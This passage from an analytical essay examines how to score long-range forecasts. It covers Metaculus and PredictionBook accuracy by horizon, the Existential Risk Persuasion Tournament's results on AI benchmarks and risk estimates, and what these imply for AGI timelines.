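Governments, companies and think tanks have published long-range forecasts since at least the 1960s. Muehlhauser tried to use them for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust its own predictions, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. This section therefore relies on 47 people's answers to questions about bombs and borders.

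Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The forecasters didn't say whether this would include a program that beats people at chess, or one that passes an IQ test and can do nothing else. People could easily disagree in the same way about whether an AGI forecast written today had come true.

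Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Even a forecast that is clear and checkable usually comes without a probability. If half of someone's predictions came true, they did well if they were 50% sure of each one, but very badly if they were 90% sure. There is usually no simple baseline either, so nobody can tell whether the successes were impressive or obvious. And since few of the organisations planned to check their forecasts, the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy.

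Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it had a problem too. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985.

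AGI contracts and platform questions avoid some of these problems because they have probabilities, deadlines and written rules. They should be much easier to score in 2040 than the forecasts of 1964 were in 2000, if the venues still exist and the definitions still make sense.

### Accuracy by horizon on forecasting platforms

Forecasting sites have far more data than Tetlock's study, and at first glance it suggests that distance hardly matters. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions and judge the results themselves. Longer forecasts appeared to be more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.140 for those more than five years ahead and 0.162 for those less than a year ahead. On Metaculus, the score got only slightly worse, from 0.151 within a year to 0.169 in the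 longest group.

Other analyses of Metaculus found almost no relationship. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, which used data from March 2023, reports a correlation of 0.01 between a question's length and its Brier score across 1,374 resolved questions. For AI questions the correlation was 0.03, but there were only 33 of them, so the true correlation could be large in either direction.

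Long-term and short-term questions are about different things, so a long-term question can be easier to forecast. For example, predicting whether a country will abolish its monarchy within five years is much easier than predicting next week's football result.

A fairer comparison follows the same question over time, as Himmelstein and colleagues did in geopolitics. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* did this for both sites and found that forecasts on a given question were generally more accurate when made closer to its resolution. The relationship disappeared or reversed only when niplav compared different questions or pooled all the forecasts. So distance does reduce accuracy on these sites, but the choice of questions hides this effect.

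### Long questions that have already resolved

Comparing forecasts on the same question still leaves out questions that haven't resolved. By March 2023, the Metaculus dataset had 5,335 questions, scheduled to resolve an average of nearly 28 years after publication. Only eight had a scorable forecast from five years before they resolved, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Metaculus started in 2015, so none of the eight could have taken ten years to resolve.

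The long questions that resolve early are also unrepresentative. Suppose 100 questions ask in 2020 whether some event will happen by 2030, and each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The correct forecast for each question is about 40%. By 2025, about 23 of the questions have resolved YES. The other 77 are still open, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can't resolve NO before then. If only the resolved questions are scored in 2025, a forecaster who gave 90% to every question will score better than one who gave the correct 40%, because every resolved question ended in YES.

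Waiting until 2030 doesn't necessarily solve the problem. By then another 17 events have happened and 60 never did. If an analyst groups the forecasts by how long the questions took to resolve, these 77 questions make up the group that took more than five years. In that group, 22% resolved YES, so the same correct forecast of 40% now looks much too high.

One of Dillon's main findings is that events on both sites happened less often than people had forecast, and the gap appeared to grow with the horizon. On PredictionBook, a rough correction fitted to past results would turn a 60% forecast into 55% for horizons under a year and 41% for horizons over five years. Dillon suggests that people neglect base rates and are reluctant to give low probabilities to distant events that sound plausible. That may well be true, but Dillon measured the horizon from the forecast to the actual resolution, which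 would produce some of the same pattern even if everybody were perfectly calibrated. Dillon also warns against using the correction as a rule for long-range forecasts.

These data don't clearly justify cutting a long-dated AGI forecast by a third. The bias may be real, but its size is unclear, and few of the questions were about anything like AGI.

The remedy is to group questions by their original deadlines and wait until every deadline in the group has passed. Tetlock's study did this, which is much of why it is valuable despite its small sample. Metaculus could do the same at the end of 2026 for its ten-year questions from 2016, and then for each later year's questions in turn, but nobody will be able to score a decent number of its 25-year questions until the 2040s.

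## Whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different long-term views

Most long-range AI forecasts can't be scored for decades, but we can already check whether people who forecast well over two or three years hold different long-term views from people who don't. If so, that might be a reason to prefer the better forecasters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to test this.

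The tournament ran from June 2022 until forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others about threats to humanity up to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

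### Similar accuracy, very different views of 2100

Some questions asked for a probability and others for a quantity, such as the cost of a kilogram of hydrogen, so raw errors can't be added together. The institute instead reported accuracy in standard deviations, which show how each person compared with the other participants. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

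Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate over three years, but they disagreed far more about the long run. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%.

The institute also compared individuals by sorting participants into four equal groups of about 42 by short-run accuracy and looking at each group's median estimate of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, so the measured ones were presumably smaller.

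Medians are a sensible choice here because the estimates vary widely, and an average would mostly reflect the few people with the highest numbers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 163 forecasts of AI extinction risk by 2100. Excluding people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million over the whole period.

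Nobody in the XPT bought contracts, so locked capital can't explain the lack of a link between short-term accuracy and long-term views. A change of traders can't explain it either, because the same people made the short-range and long-range forecasts. The cause would presumably affect forecasting platforms as well as markets.

### What a correlation with beliefs can show

The XPT compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs. Short-run accuracy could be related to those beliefs but not to long-run accuracy, or the reverse, and the XPT couldn't measure long-run accuracy because nobody knows what will happen by 2100.

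Suppose the right estimate of some long-term risk is 5%. Four people with good short-run scores estimate it at 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, while four people with bad scores estimate it at 1%, 2%, 8% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the estimates. But the people with good scores are off by an average of half a percentage point, and the others by 3.5 points. Skill has carried over even though the correlation is zero. The only clue would be that the people with good scores agree with each other more, which a comparison of medians wouldn't show.

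A strong correlation could also be misleading. Sempere worried about the habit of expecting little change. If everyone with a good short-run score had that habit, they might all give very low risks for 2100, and we still wouldn't know whether it leads to accurate forecasts over 78 years.

The result is therefore a reason not to choose between long-run views by their holders' short-run scores, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to transfer. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters give about the same long-run answers on average, a forecasting platform will barely change its combined forecast by giving more weight to people with good short-run records.

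Other forecasters with good records also disagree about the long run. Samotsvety, the group that Sempere belongs to, put the chance of AI escaping human control and taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The XPT superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The definitions differ, and Samotsvety's estimate came from only 13 people, but definitions alone can't easily explain a twelvefold gap. Readers who want to rely on the forecasters with the best track records would still have to choose between these estimates.

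In an earlier analysis of the XPT, better forecasters seemed to be less worried about AI. The analysis used reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, and the people who scored best also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that the others agreed.

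There is some evidence that people at the other extreme make this mistake. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of long-run AI risk. This would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

### People who agree until 2040

Karger and colleagues also found that the strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, and do so more freely when the outcome won't embarrass them soon. This would support the premise about missing feedback.

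The same pattern could come from a disagreement about when the danger begins. Suppose two people think AI has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction in each year up to 2040. After that, one expects the annual risk to stay the same, and the other expects it to rise to 0.5% because AI will be much more powerful. Their estimates of the total risk by 2100 would be about 0.8% and 26%, respectively. But they would give identical answers to every question about extinction risk before 2040, so we couldn't use their scores on those questions to tell who was right.

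In this example, one person's forecast becomes extreme only at long range, but neither person is reasoning badly. It's harder to explain this way why believers in AI risk overestimated other people's concern. That mistake suggests at least some of them hadn't properly considered why other people disagreed, though they could still be right about AI.

The risk estimates also depend on both when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, which are separate questions for AGI contracts. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks it will be safe could give the same extinction risk as someone who expects a dangerous AGI in 2095. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when asked to assume that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. The correlations with risk therefore don't directly show whether accurate forecasters expect AGI earlier or later than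 others do.

### How noise could hide a real link

A correlation near zero would be more informative if 38 questions measured skill well, but some people will score well by luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If it is 0.25, people's scores on these 38 questions would correlate at only 0.25 with their scores on another 38 of the same kind.

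Luck in the scores weakens any correlation with beliefs. If beliefs are measured perfectly,

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.25, the measured correlation will average 0.15 (0.3 times the square root of 0.25). With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.077, so 0.15 is roughly two standard errors from zero. A study of this size would fail to detect the correlation about half the time.

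A true correlation of 0.3 would matter, because the beliefs of the most accurate quarter would differ from those of the least accurate quarter by about three quarters of a standard deviation on average. But if the reliability is 0.25, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. The 0.25 is illustrative, and a higher reliability would narrow this range. Beliefs about 2100 are also measured imperfectly, since many people would presumably give a different number if asked again a month later, and this weakens the measured correlation further.

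The participants were also unusually similar in skill. The organisers had chosen them for their forecasting records or their expertise, and on average they were far more skilled than the public. A relationship between skill and views is harder to detect when skill varies so little, so short-run skill might be related to long-run views across the whole population and still show little relationship within the XPT.

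Two real links between accuracy and AI risk estimates could also have cancelled out when accuracy was averaged over all 38 questions. Participants who expect little change would do well on questions about nuclear weapons or carbon capture and badly on questions about AI benchmarks. If they also give low estimates of AI risk, accuracy would go with low risk estimates on the first group of questions and with high ones on the AI questions. Calculating the correlation for the AI questions alone would help check this, but with fewer questions, luck would matter even more.

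### The misses on AI benchmarks

Nearly everyone erred in the same direction on the AI questions. Three asked about benchmark scores: MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

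| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How surprising this should have been depends on whether the four outcomes share a cause. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one breakthrough would produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The true chance must be much closer to 2.3%, since all four were tests of language models in the same few years. Even so, a forecaster who gave an event a 2.3% chance and then saw it happen should suspect that her view of AI was wrong.

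The experts did better than the superforecasters, but here too the outcomes may not be independent. The results favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes are treated as independent events, but only by between 2 and 4 to 1 if they amount to one event. This is useful but not overwhelming evidence that the experts understood near-term AI progress better.

Superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI probably spent around $60 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

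Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups had such similar overall scores.

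### Why "no change" was hard to beat

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, didn't beat either rule. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

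Predicting "no change" did well in the tournament, even though AI improved so much, because AI benchmarks were only part of the 38 questions. Many of the others concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change little in three years. Predicting no change would have failed badly on MATH, but it did well enough on these other questions to do well on average.

Simple rules such as predicting no change or extending a trend do well on short questions, which makes it a problem to judge AGI forecasts by short-run scores. A forecaster who always predicts no change would say every year that AGI won't arrive, and would be right until the year it does. Extending a trend is more promising, but the forecaster has to choose which trend. Benchmark scores, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the economic value of AI may all give different dates.

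In an older analysis of its own AI questions, Metaculus found that its combined forecasts did better than naive baselines. Some people had described its performance on yes-or-no AI questions as close to chance, but Metaculus argued that its Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. That is an improvement of about 17%, which shows real but modest skill. Forecasters did better on questions about quantities than on yes-or-no questions. Always predicting 50% is a much easier baseline to beat than extending a trend.

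### Should a short-run miss move the date of AGI?

If forecasters in 2022 expected AI to improve too slowly, their dates for AGI may also have been too late. The simplest argument for a correction assumes that they were right about how much progress AGI requires but wrong about the speed. The XPT superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, then 38 years away. If AI is improving twice as fast as they expected, the same progress would take 19 years, and the median would move to 2041.

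The weakness of this argument is that benchmarks may measure only part of the distance. Let T be the expected time, k the factor by which forecasters underestimated the speed of benchmark progress, and s the share of the remaining time that depends on the abilities benchmarks measure. If the rest takes as long as expected, the corrected time is

T × (s/k + 1 − s)

When everything depends on those abilities, s is 1 and the answer is 19 years, as before. If only half does, the answer is 28.5 years, or around 2050. If only a tenth does, it is about 36 years, and the correction is hardly worth making. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of progress happen one after the other. If they happen at the same time and benchmark progress isn't the bottleneck, speeding it up doesn't bring AGI forward.

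To illustrate the same point with probabilities, suppose a superforecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 90% chance that it is on a slow one. The chance of all four AI results happening is 60% on the fast path and 5% on the slow one. She thinks AGI by 2030 has a 10% chance on the fast path and no chance on the slow one, so her overall forecast is 1%. After seeing the results, she should raise the chance of the fast path to 57% and her forecast for AGI by 2030 to nearly 6%.

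That is a big change from one piece of evidence, and a forecaster who stayed at 1% would need to explain why. She might have thought from the start that AGI was equally unlikely on both paths, because good exam results have little to do with replacing human workers. In that case, the same results would leave her forecast at 1%. The size of the correction therefore depends almost entirely on how closely she thinks benchmarks and AGI are connected, which she can't learn from the benchmark results alone.

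The connection may be fairly loose, because companies can train their models for the abilities that a well-known benchmark measures, so scores may rise faster than usefulness at ordinary work. On the other hand, olympiad problems are new each year, so a gold medal can't come from memorising the answers. If AI were becoming more capable in general, one would also expect progress on very different tests at once.

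### Forecasts of the parts and of the whole

The XPT provides an unusual check on whether people base their AGI dates on forecasts of measurable trends. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates when a company could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its inputs include forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. When the tournament's organisers entered the superforecasters' answers on these subjects, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly, counting transformative AI as having arrived if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year.

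The superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject Cotra's model. Enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to use it, and 15% growth is a demanding test. But the gap is nearly tenfold, so they clearly didn't derive their direct answer from the trends as the model does. Even if their hardware price forecasts proved badly wrong, we couldn't tell how far to adjust their answer on transformative AI without knowing what they based it on.

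The wording of the question also changed the superforecasters' answers a great deal. They gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or cause an equally large transformation. Anyone correcting their AGI date has to choose one of these forecasts first, and that choice could easily affect the resulting date more than the correction does.

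### Newer forecasts of AI

Any correction based on the XPT applies to forecasts made in 2022. Forecasters in 2026 know the results on the MATH benchmark and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and many have presumably changed their dates already. Moving a 2026 date earlier because of errors made in 2022 might count the same evidence twice. A further correction makes sense only if forecasters still underestimate the pace of AI progress.

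Some evidence suggests that experts are underestimating AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. In a 2026 report on the panel's views about AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd reached a similar conclusion. Forecasters have therefore kept erring in the same direction for several years, even though they could have learned from the error.

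In LEAP's long-range forecasts, superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

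These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only after that. Comparing 2047 with the XPT's 2060 also doesn't show how much forecasters have changed their minds, because the definitions and the people were different. A better test would be to follow the same LEAP participants as short-run results come in and check whether those with the best scores change their AGI dates differently from the rest.

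Shorter surveys could help as well. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey that asked people to forecast the year's AI developments. One purpose of the survey is to track whether events are roughly following the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. A year of fast benchmark progress would fit that scenario, but it would also fit a world in which progress stays fast for a while and automated research never produces a sudden surge. The two worlds look alike until the surge is due, so a forecaster could predict 2025 perfectly and still be wrong about the surge, which is the most important part of the scenario.

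### What resolves in 2030

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. The institute will then be able, for the first time, to compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight. This will directly test whether the ranking of forecasters holds over eight years, though not whether it holds to 2100. The institute can also check whether people who do well over eight years hold different views about the end of the century from less accurate forecasters.

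The question closest to the AGI contracts is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but the outcome both groups expected would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%) and do almost nothing to settle their disagreement. Like the contracts on company announcements, the question also depends on what somebody is willing to call AGI.

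Other questions measure AI's effects in ways that depend less on the use of a word. They include:

- US spending on computer research and development
- the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work
- the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services

Another question covers the date of the first publicly known advanced AI. Outside AI, the 2030 questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, green hydrogen, carbon capture, deadly disease outbreaks and nuclear weapons. The climate questions will show whether forecasters' shared tendency to overestimate certain technologies lasts.

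More questions will also reduce the role of luck in accuracy scores. If another 38 similar questions resolve, a reliability of 0.25 would rise to 0.40. A true correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and beliefs would then appear as about 0.19 instead of 0.15, and the chance of detecting it with 169 people would rise from about 50% to roughly 70%. If the correlation is still near zero in 2030, noise will be a less plausible explanation.
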